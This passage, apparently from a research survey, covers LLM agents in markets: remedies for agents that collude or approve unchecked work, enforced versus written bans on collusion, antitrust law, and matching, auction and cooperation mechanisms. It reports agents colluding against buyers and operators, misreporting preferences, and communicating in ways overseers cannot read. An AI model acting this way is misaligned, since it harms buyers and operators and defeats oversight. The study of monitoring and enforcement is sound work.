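The most reliable remedy was to make the rule possible to follow. Cahyono told agents that they could now send complete logs, and planted faulty work for one agent in each pair to check. The agents with a history of collusion accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces, so they were evidently willing to check the evidence once they could get it.

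Luo and colleagues instead trained Qwen3.6-27B to follow the rule even when its requirement could not be met. During training, an agent always lost a point for accepting without a complete log and received no penalty for rejecting without one. With the log, it gained a point for a correct verdict and lost one for a wrong verdict. On new task sequences, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the logs fell from 65 to 1 percent, with no measurable drop in the number of tasks they solved. The trained agent also mostly followed the rule when paired with an untrained partner, accepting without the log in 8.5 percent of its verdicts.

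These remedies may not work as well for bidders. Cahyono also tried a pricing game and an auction, but neither gave a usable test. In the checking task, an agent without memories goes back to rejecting, so any remaining acceptance must come from its history. New sellers had no similar habit of competing to return to. Markets also keep rewarding collusion, so the closest comparison is the rows where the reward continues. In those rows, DeepSeek still colluded in 79 percent of episodes after both memories were erased. Most markets have no impossible rule to repair. An operator that controls all the agents could train them, but competing firms choose their own models and may profit from agents that collude.

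### A written prohibition and an enforced one

The simplest measure in a market is to tell agents not to collude. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written prohibition with rules that a program enforced. Two agents each ran a firm and decided how much of two products to make, and prices fell as total output rose (Cournot competition). The agents couldn't message each other, but they saw past quantities, prices and profits.

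The firms can collude by dividing the market. In an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues, which this one follows, the price of each product is 100 minus half its total output. One firm can make the first product for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs are reversed. If both maximise their own profit each round, each makes 46.7 units of its cheaper product and 26.7 of the other. The price is 63.33 and each firm earns 1,444. If each makes only its cheaper product and limits output to 60, the price rises to 70 and each earns 1,800.

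Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash against copies of themselves and against one another. They ran 90 markets under each of three conditions. In the first, agents had no rules about collusion. In the second, their prompts prohibited collusion and market division. In the third, a program checked the public record each round and could issue warnings, fines and temporary suspensions. Fines took 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Agents could earn credits towards lower fines by returning to competitive behaviour, and each received a notice every round explaining its status.

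| Measure | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion level (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Markets at the most severe level | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Market concentration above the competitive level | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Specialisation of the more specialised firm above the competitive level | 137% | 125% | 27% |

Enforcement lowered the average collusion level for all six combinations of models. The written prohibition had inconsistent effects, lowering the level from 3.20 to 2.40 for pairs of Grok agents but raising it from 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents.

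In theory, a penalty deters collusion if its expected cost at least equals the gain. With the numbers above, dividing the market brings each firm an extra 356 per round. A fine of 35 percent of 1,800 is 630, so the enforcer would have to impose it in at least 56 percent of rounds. In the experiment, the threat of fines alone did not prevent collusion. The program took action in 81 of the 90 markets and imposed 427 fines in total, so agents often stopped colluding only after a penalty, or not at all.

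It is also unclear how much buyers gained. The program fined firms mainly for concentration and specialisation, and the collusion level is calculated from the same two measures, so agents may have learned to satisfy the program without competing much harder on price. Total profit fell from 79,829 to 66,815, but fines account for some of the drop. Prices and total output would be a more independent test. The notices may also have helped by reminding agents of the rules every round. A fourth condition with notices but no fines would show how much they helped.

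The enforcer needed every firm's output of each product in every round, firms that kept the same identity, and thresholds based on what competition would look like. It didn't have to read any messages or private reasoning. The thresholds are easy to calculate in a simulation where the designers set the costs and demand. A real regulator would have to estimate them, and some firms specialise because they are better at making one product, not because they are colluding.

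### Remedies from human markets

The measures that Idowu and colleagues collect from human markets depend on different assumptions about the agents.

| Remedy | Must someone fear a penalty? | Must identities be stable? | Must messages be readable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines and exclusion | Yes | Yes | No, if bids or prices are enough evidence |
| Leniency for informers | Usually | Yes | Often, to check a report |
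| Monitoring | Not to detect collusion | Yes, to find patterns over time | Only if messages are what it monitors |
| Changes to market structure | No | No | No |

In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck manufacturers €2.93 billion for a price cartel. Fines work on firms because owners and managers want to keep their money. A program that learns from rewards can respond similarly. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation in which a large enough penalty for pricing above the market average reduced collusion among such programs almost to zero. A language model that isn't being retrained learns of a fine only through text, so how the fine is explained matters. In Cahyono's experiment, an explained penalty worked much better than an unexplained one on GPT-6-Luna but had little effect on the other two models.

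A developer can also replace a punished agent with a slightly modified copy, and it is hard to say when the copy counts as a new agent. A marketplace can avoid this question by fining or excluding the principal, who then has a reason to choose an agent that doesn't collude.

**Leniency for informers.** Many competition authorities offer immunity to the first cartel member that confesses, which is how the truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. An agent could receive similar protection for reporting collusion and supplying its own logs. But this only works if the agent recognises that it is colluding, and two agents that gradually came to charge high prices may have no agreement to report. The marketplace would also have to check each report, because an agent could falsely accuse a competitor, especially if the reward were large.

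Idowu and colleagues describe a proposal by Banerjee (2023) to guarantee the revenue of the first seller to cut its price if its rivals retaliate by cutting theirs. Suppose two owners each rent out a block for 90 and share the customers. With the guarantee, either owner can undercut the other without fearing a price war, so that threat no longer keeps the price high. In theory, both owners then return to competitive prices and nobody has to pay the guarantee. The scheme requires only public prices, not confessions, but it would do little if the agents had never considered undercutting or if the threat of retaliation had no effect on them.

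**Monitoring.** Authorities already use statistical screens to look for suspicious bidding patterns in public procurement, such as firms taking turns winning. Agents can be monitored more closely, because operators can record every message, bid and tool call. Interpreting those records is harder. Copies of one model may submit similar bids without coordinating, so a screen designed for human bidders could raise many false alarms. An operator could first run the same agents in separate auctions, where they can't respond to one another, and measure how similar their bids are. It would then investigate only if their bids were more similar when they competed in the same auction.

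Messages are useful evidence when agents discuss their plans openly, but the Colosseum results show that agents can send innocent messages while making harmful choices. Language models can also communicate in ways an overseer can't read. Monitoring should therefore cover bids and outcomes as well as messages. Nakamura and colleagues report that auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records each reduced collusion. They also recommend closer supervision of agents that control resources others need, because coalitions in the hospital simulation achieved their aims more reliably when they included the supply agent.

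**Changes to market structure.** An owner can make collusion harder without identifying any colluders. With sealed bids, a bidder can break an agreement and win before the others can respond, whereas in an open auction the others can see the higher bid and answer it at once. This need not conflict with the finding that agents bid more accurately when the price rises in steps, because the clock auctions in that experiment hid when rivals dropped out. That design keeps the decision simple while giving bidders less information about one another.

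Limiting information between auctions has a similar effect. The Commission made container shipping companies stop announcing price increases they hadn't committed to, because rivals could use the announcements to coordinate. A marketplace for agents could delay its price reports or publish only averages. It could also give bidders a new pseudonym each night, so that A can't recognise B and return a favour. The marketplace would still need a private record of real identities to fine repeat offenders.

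New competitors can also disrupt collusion. Three French mobile operators had avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth, Free Mobile, entered the market in 2012 and forced them to respond. Among agents, the number of competitors and the mix of models both affect collusion, though the evidence on mixing models is inconsistent. The owner of the computing block can also set a minimum price. With a minimum of 60, A would pay 60 instead of 40 when B stays out, which recovers 20 of the 25 the owner would have lost. But if the minimum is higher than the block is worth to anyone that night, the block goes unused.

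Idowu and colleagues' fifth group of measures concerns how organisations are run. Some procurement authorities, for example, require bidders to certify that they prepared their bids independently. Prompting an agent to promise the same would probably do no more than the written prohibition did. A certificate signed by the principal is more useful, because a person or firm can be held to it.

### Agreements and parallel conduct in law

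Competition law puts its obligations on firms and people, so the legal question is how an agent's conduct affects its principal's liability. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court confirmed that a complaint alleging parallel conduct must also allege facts that suggest an agreement. In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers both agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing, even without a formal agreement. A firm may still respond independently to what its rivals do.

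Two firms that tell their agents to fix prices together commit the same offence as they would without the software. In the EU, a firm can't escape responsibility by blaming the program. The law firm Linklaters' *Agentic AI* cites the Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which say that pricing practices that are illegal offline will very probably be illegal online. The law is less clear if the agents agree on a price in private messages and neither firm asked for it or knew about it. The messages look like an agreement, but a court would still have to decide whether they count as one between the firms.

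Enforcers have even more trouble acting against agents that only watch and match one another's prices. Buyers may pay as much as they would under a secret deal, but without communication or other evidence of coordination, the conduct is generally lawful in the United States and Europe. The British competition authority accepts in *AI and collusion* (CMA, 2026) that AI systems told to maximise profits may learn to coordinate without any human intending it. The European Commission's chief competition economist, Emanuele Tarantino, has said that agents colluding on their own initiative require "serious reflections" from enforcers, according to MLex's *AI agents need close antitrust attention, EU's chief competition economist says*. The Commission's antitrust department is also looking for warning signs in pricing algorithms on a large scale, according to a March 2026 statement reported in Baker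 McKenzie's *Global antitrust enforcement priorities*.

In the EU's Eturas case, travel agencies received a message through a shared booking system about a common limit on discounts. Mondaq's *Europe steps up antitrust enforcement against algorithmic pricing* explains that firms that coordinate through a shared system can break Article 101 without an explicit agreement, unless they publicly distance themselves from the coordination or report it. The case depended partly on whether the agencies knew about the message. If an agent reads such a message, adjusts its prices and never tells its principal, a court would have to decide whether the principal knew. A firm can reduce its risk of liability by having its agent pass on any message about competitors' prices to a person who can object.

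## Do auctions and matching rules allocate better than free negotiation?

With an auction or a matching rule, agents send bids or rankings to an operator, and a program decides who gets what. Agents that don't talk can't stall in conversation or pressure one another into a bad deal, but they can still misreport their preferences.

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* compared five matching rules with free negotiation. Five applicants each looked for a place with one of five partners, which were companies, high schools or nurseries. There were no payments, and every agent could see everyone's preferences. The researchers registered their hypotheses and main analyses before collecting data, so they couldn't choose comparisons based on the results.

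The study tested each matching for stability and efficiency. A matching is stable if no applicant and company would both prefer each other to the partners they got. In this study, it is efficient if no other matching would make one applicant better off without making another worse off.

### Three agents and three machines

Suppose agents A, B and C each need one of three machines, X, Y and Z, which their owners lend out for free. Each agent ranks the machines, and each owner ranks the agents. (Z's ranking makes no difference here.)

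| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | X | Y | Z |
| Agent B | Y | X | Z |
| Agent C | X | Y | Z |
| Machine X | B | C | A |
| Machine Y | A | B | C |

Under the Boston mechanism, named after the city's former system for school admissions, every acceptance is final. A and C apply for X, which accepts C, while B applies for Y and gets it. Y, A's second choice, is now taken, so A ends up with Z. If A had ranked Y first, it would have got Y, because Y ranks A above B.

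Deferred acceptance makes each acceptance provisional. X again holds C and rejects A, but A can now take Y from B. B then applies to X and displaces C. C applies to Y, is rejected, and gets Z. A gets Y by reporting honestly, and no applicant can gain by misreporting under this rule.

The result is stable but wasteful, because A has Y and B has X, and both would like to swap. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance identifies the cause, which is that C's temporary hold on X pushed A out even though C later lost X. The rule removes X from C's list and starts again. A now gets X, B gets Y, and C still gets Z. The new matching is not stable, because C prefers X to Z and X ranks C above A.

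A has the lowest priority at X, so ranking Y first looks like a sensible precaution. Its effect depends on the rule:

| Rule | A's machine if it reports honestly | A's machine if it ranks Y first |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | Z | Y |
| Deferred acceptance | Y | Y |
| Efficiency-adjusted | X | Y |

The study tested two other rules that never reward an applicant for lying. Random serial dictatorship lets applicants choose in a random order and ignores the companies' rankings. Top trading cycles lets applicants trade their priorities. In the example, A has top priority at Y and B has it at X, so they trade and both get their first choice.

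### Results of the matching study

In the negotiated markets, an applicant and a company exchanged one message each per round, for up to 30 rounds. Software paired them at random in one version, and applicants chose whom to approach in the other. The researchers ran each type of market 100 times for each of 30 combinations of model, scenario and preferences. The models were GPT-5.2, with reasoning switched off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

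| Market | Stable matchings | Efficient matchings | Honest rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation, random pairs | At most 60% | At most 46% | – |
| Negotiation, chosen partners | Mostly below 70% | Mostly below 70% | – |
| Deferred acceptance | At least 86% | High only where a stable matching could also be efficient | Mostly near 100% |
| Efficiency-adjusted | Lower than deferred acceptance | Mostly 60–100% | 87% where lying could pay |
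| Boston | Lower than deferred acceptance | Lower than the efficiency-adjusted rule | Lowest of the five |
| Random serial dictatorship | Lower than deferred acceptance | At least 99% | 99–100% |
| Top trading cycles | Lower than deferred acceptance | Mostly 80–100%, but below 50% in some job markets | Mostly 70–90% with Gemini, higher with GPT |

The central rules usually did better than negotiation, but negotiation sometimes did as well or better. When applicants chose their partners, three combinations produced stable matchings in 99 or 100 percent of runs. With one set of preferences, GPT-5.2 agents negotiated efficient matchings 88 percent of the time, and in some scenarios this beat top trading cycles and the efficiency-adjusted rule.

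Under Boston, agents that misreported often got a better partner than they would have if everyone had been honest. The rule is simple, and an agent that can see all the rankings can work out which first choices are hopeless. Under the efficiency-adjusted rule, misreporting could in theory have helped with two of the five sets of preferences, but agents that tried it often ended up worse off. To find a helpful lie, an agent has to trace a chain of provisional acceptances and predict which ones the rule will cancel. It is unclear from the study whether agents misunderstood the rule or overthought it. A's precaution in the example shows how a lie that works under Boston can backfire.

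Agents were more honest than people. With the same two sets of preferences, 95 percent of agents ranked honestly under deferred acceptance and 87 percent under the efficiency-adjusted rule, compared with about 55 and 70 percent of people in an earlier experiment. Unlike the agents, people were more honest under the efficiency-adjusted rule, even though that rule can reward lying. The prompts printed for the two rules are identical, which would undermine this comparison if the agents had received the same text. This looks like a copying error, because the agents' rankings differed consistently between the rules and they had only the prompt to tell them which rule applied.

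Some agents named the rules in their reasoning, although the prompts didn't name them. These agents may have been recalling textbook advice, which wouldn't help with a rule that an operator had just invented. Across all the markets, matchings were also less often efficient when the story was about jobs (60 percent) than when it was about schools or nurseries (67 percent).

Three features of the design favoured the central rules. First, agents played the companies in the negotiated markets, but under the central rules the program used the companies' true rankings. A real company could misreport its rankings, and no stable matching rule can make honest reporting the best choice for both sides. Second, acceptances in the negotiated markets were final, as they are under the Boston rule, so a company that accepted early couldn't switch to a better applicant. Letting agents accept provisionally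 might have closed some of the gap without a central rule. Third, the agents could negotiate only over who matched with whom, and not over salaries, hours or deadlines, which removed one of the main reasons to negotiate.

### Sharing in proportion to bids

An operator can divide a resource such as bandwidth among several agents instead of choosing a single winner. Under the Kelly mechanism, which Frank Kelly proposed for communication networks in 1997, each agent pays its bid and receives a share equal to that bid divided by the sum of all bids.

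Suppose the computing block can be divided, and any fraction of it is worth that fraction of 90 to A and of 65 to B. If A bids *x* and B bids *y*, A gains 90*x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*. A's best bid satisfies 90*y* = (*x* + *y*)², and B's satisfies 65*x* = (*x* + *y*)². Both conditions hold when A bids 21.9 and B bids 15.8.

| | A's share | Operator's income | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional sharing, each bids in its own interest | 58% | 37.7 | 79.5 |
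| Proportional sharing, both cut their bids by 90% | 58% | 3.8 | 79.5 |
| Second-price auction of the whole block | 100% | 65 | 90 |

Proportional sharing loses surplus here because B gets 42 percent of something A values more. In the worst case, self-interested bidding loses a quarter of the possible surplus. The rule is simple and gives every bidder a share, but that share may be too small to be useful. If two mobile services bid 2 and 1 for 60 MHz, they get 40 and 20. If the second service needs 25 MHz to meet its delay limit, the operator has to reserve that amount first and share out only the rest.

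The rule is vulnerable to collusion, as the second row of the table shows. If all agents cut their bids by the same factor, the shares don't change and only the operator loses. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested whether agents based on Gemini Pro would do this. Two agents each valued the whole resource at 2. If each follows its own interest, each bids 0.50 and gains 0.50. If both bid 0.10, each gains 0.90.

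The result depended on the prompt. Agents told to maximise their gain in the current round ended up at the self-interested bids. Agents told only to maximise their total gain over several rounds changed their bids slowly, and their final bids depended on their starting bids. Agents cooperated when the researchers explained that lowering all the bids would save everyone money, suggested signalling with a low bid, and told them to punish a rival that took advantage. One agent then dropped to 0.10 and the other to 0.20. The lower bidder got only a third of the resource but still gained 0.57, so it stayed at 0.10 and waited for the other to follow.

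The paper calls the outcome the best for social welfare, using a measure that adds up the agents' gains and leaves out the operator's income, which falls from 1.00 to 0.20 when both bid 0.10. The agents value the resource equally, so its total value is 2 however they share it. By the definitions used for auctions, the agents' coordinated low bids are collusion against the operator. The evidence that agents would collude without being told to is weak, because the prompt told them what to do and the paper plots only three trials.

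An operator can make such coordination harder by publishing only the sum of the bids. Yao, Chen and Zhang found that cooperation among more than two agents failed when they saw only the total, even though the total is all an agent needs to calculate its best bid. Publishing only the total doesn't help with two agents, since each can subtract its own bid to find the other's.

### A claim that VCG fails for language models

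The VCG rule charges each agent for the loss its presence causes the others, which makes honest reporting each agent's best choice. Guo (2026) claims to prove in a doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon*, that this fails for language-model agents because the same model can value the same outcome differently under different prompts. According to the theorem, some assignment of prompts always gives at least one agent a reason to misreport.

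Suppose an agent prefers outcome *a* under its actual prompt but would prefer outcome *b* under another. It reports the values it would have had under the other prompt, so the rule picks *b* instead of *a*. Let *D* be how much more the agent really values *a* than *b*, and *α* how much more the other agents value *a* than *b*.

If the agent's lie switches the outcome from *a*, the agent loses *D* in value and the others lose *α*. Its VCG charge rises by *α*, so its gain from the lie is −(*D* + *α*). The rule would have picked *a* because *a* had the highest total value, so *D* + *α* can't be negative and the agent can't gain by lying.

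Guo instead arrives at a gain of *α* − *D*, which can be positive, because the formula in the proof reverses the sign of the VCG charge and so pays agents for the losses they cause. Suppose the block is worth 50 to A and 65 to B. Under that formula, A could bid 90, take the block and receive 65 for displacing B, gaining 115 in total. Under the real rule, A would pay 65 for something worth 50. Guo's proof therefore doesn't refute VCG. The second prompt only supplies a false report, and the standard proof already covers every false report an agent could make.

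Prompt-dependent values are still a serious problem, but the problem arises before the auction. Suppose A's principal values the block at 90, but the agent estimates that value at 90 when the job is described as "urgent" and at 50 when it is described as "routine". With the second wording, A bids 50, B wins, and surplus falls from 90 to 65. The agent reported its estimate honestly and the rule worked as designed, but nobody had established what the block was worth to the principal. The principal could supply the number, or have the agent estimate it under several wordings and ask for guidance if the estimates differ. The value also has to stay fixed once bidding starts, or a rival's message could change it.

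Guo's running example is a compliance assistant that answers to a bank, its regulator and its auditors, each with its own prompt. Because these three principals have different aims, an auction should treat the model as three bidders, each with its own valuation, instead of looking for a single true preference.

Guo recommends obviously strategy-proof mechanisms, such as the rising clock that helped weaker models bid accurately. These help agents that struggle to see why they should bid honestly, but a clock won't make an unstable valuation stable. In Guo's bound, the risk that an agent's preference reverses partway through grows with the number of decisions, and a clock may require dozens of decisions where a sealed bid requires one.

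### Contracts, mediators and reputation

Auctions and matching rules decide who gets a resource, but they don't stop agents from overusing one they already share. Agents need a reason to limit their use, and *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways to provide one, using six language models and four games, including the prisoner's dilemma.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each decide whether to hold back or take too much. If both hold back, each gets 2. If both take too much, each gets 1. If only one does, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Taking too much is therefore better for each agent whatever the other does, and without any added mechanism all six models did so throughout. The four mechanisms change the incentives in different ways:

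- **Repetition.** The same two agents keep playing and remember what happened, so they can punish a betrayal, as colluding sellers can punish an undercut.
- **Reputation.** Agents meet new partners each round but can see their past behaviour. It helps to know whom a partner betrayed, because an agent that punished a cheat looks the same as a cheat if only its own moves are visible.
- **Mediation.** Agents can let a third party choose for them. It holds back for both if both delegate, and takes too much on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. If one agent delegates, the other gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by acting for itself.
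- **Contracts.** Agents agree on payments that depend on what they do. If an agent that takes too much while the other holds back has to pay the other 2, its 3 shrinks to 1, and the agent that held back gets 2 instead of nothing.

Contracts and mediation worked best among capable models. Repetition became much less effective when agents faced a variety of partners. The two Gemini 3 models performed best overall. Cooperation increased when Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which the models that earned more became more common. Without the mechanisms, the same selection would favour selfish agents.

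The agents' explanations mostly referred to their own interest, so these mechanisms don't depend on goodwill, but they do need enforcement. A contract needs someone who can see what each agent took and collect the payment, and a mediator needs the power to act for those who delegate. The games also had known payoffs and only a few possible moves. Four households sharing an energy reserve would first have to agree on how much each may draw and the penalty for a breach, and they could stall or deceive one another while negotiating those terms. These mechanisms can also help agents collude. A and B could take turns staying out of the auction without having to trust each other if they could sign an enforceable contract to do so.

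### Work that takes several steps

Many jobs need several resources or pass through several stages, and an operator can auction these one at a time. The Agora system auctions each step of a problem, correcting models' confidence before comparing their bids. Separate auctions suit work in which nobody knows what the next step requires until the previous one is finished.

But an agent that needs everything or nothing then takes a risk. Suppose A needs processors and storage together and values the pair at 90. B wants only the processors and values them at 30, and C wants only the storage and values it at 50. A should get both, since 90 is more than the combined 80 for B and C. If the operator sells the processors first, A can win them for 30 and then buy the storage for 50, leaving a gain of 10. But if the storage turns out to be worth 95 to C, A loses the second auction and has paid 30 for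 processors it can't use. If A stays out of the first auction to avoid this, B gets the processors, and surplus in the original case falls from 90 to 80.

An auction for the whole bundle removes the risk, because A either gets both resources or pays nothing. The operator could also let the winner of the processors return them for a fee if it fails to get the storage. That limits A's loss but may leave the processors idle if B has made other plans.

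### What a central rule costs

A matching rule can require very little communication and computation. In the matching study, a central rule needed five rankings, whereas a negotiated market with random pairs could take up to 300 messages. Deferred acceptance then processes at most 25 applications, apart from any reruns under the efficiency-adjusted version. Auctions for bundles require much more of both. Ten different resources can form 1,023 bundles, and agents may not be able to state a value for every one. For VCG, the operator also has to find the best allocation once with all the agents and once more for each winner, with that winner left out.

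A central rule also requires agents to reveal a lot. In a second-price auction, A tells the operator it would pay up to 90, even if the price turns out to be 65. A dishonest operator could invent a bid of 89 and charge A that amount. If the operator sells to A every night, it could also use tonight's bid to set tomorrow's minimum price. A rising-clock auction reveals less, because the price stops rising when B drops out and the operator doesn't learn how much more A would have paid.

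Bidders can limit some of this abuse by submitting encrypted bids and revealing them only after the deadline. The operator then can't add a bid after seeing the others, although it could still enter a fake bidder beforehand. Once the bids are revealed, anyone can recalculate the result. Checking the models behind the bids takes far more computation. Guo reports that cryptographically proving a neural network ran as claimed takes 110 to 190 times as much computation for each non-linear operation as running it.

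The operator also needs software to reject messages that break the procedure, such as a late bid or a second acceptance from a company with no vacancy, though this software would still let a dishonest ranking through.

The hardest drawback to measure is lost flexibility. An auction for the whole night won't reveal that A needs the machine only until two in the morning and that B would be happy to start then. The operator has to think of a split and offer it, while two agents negotiating might find it themselves. One compromise is to let agents negotiate the terms of a deal and have a central rule choose among the proposals, as in the simulated freight market. If A and B submit a joint bid to split the night, the operator can compare it with C's bid for the whole night. But letting bidders talk before the auction also gives them a chance to agree to keep their bids low.
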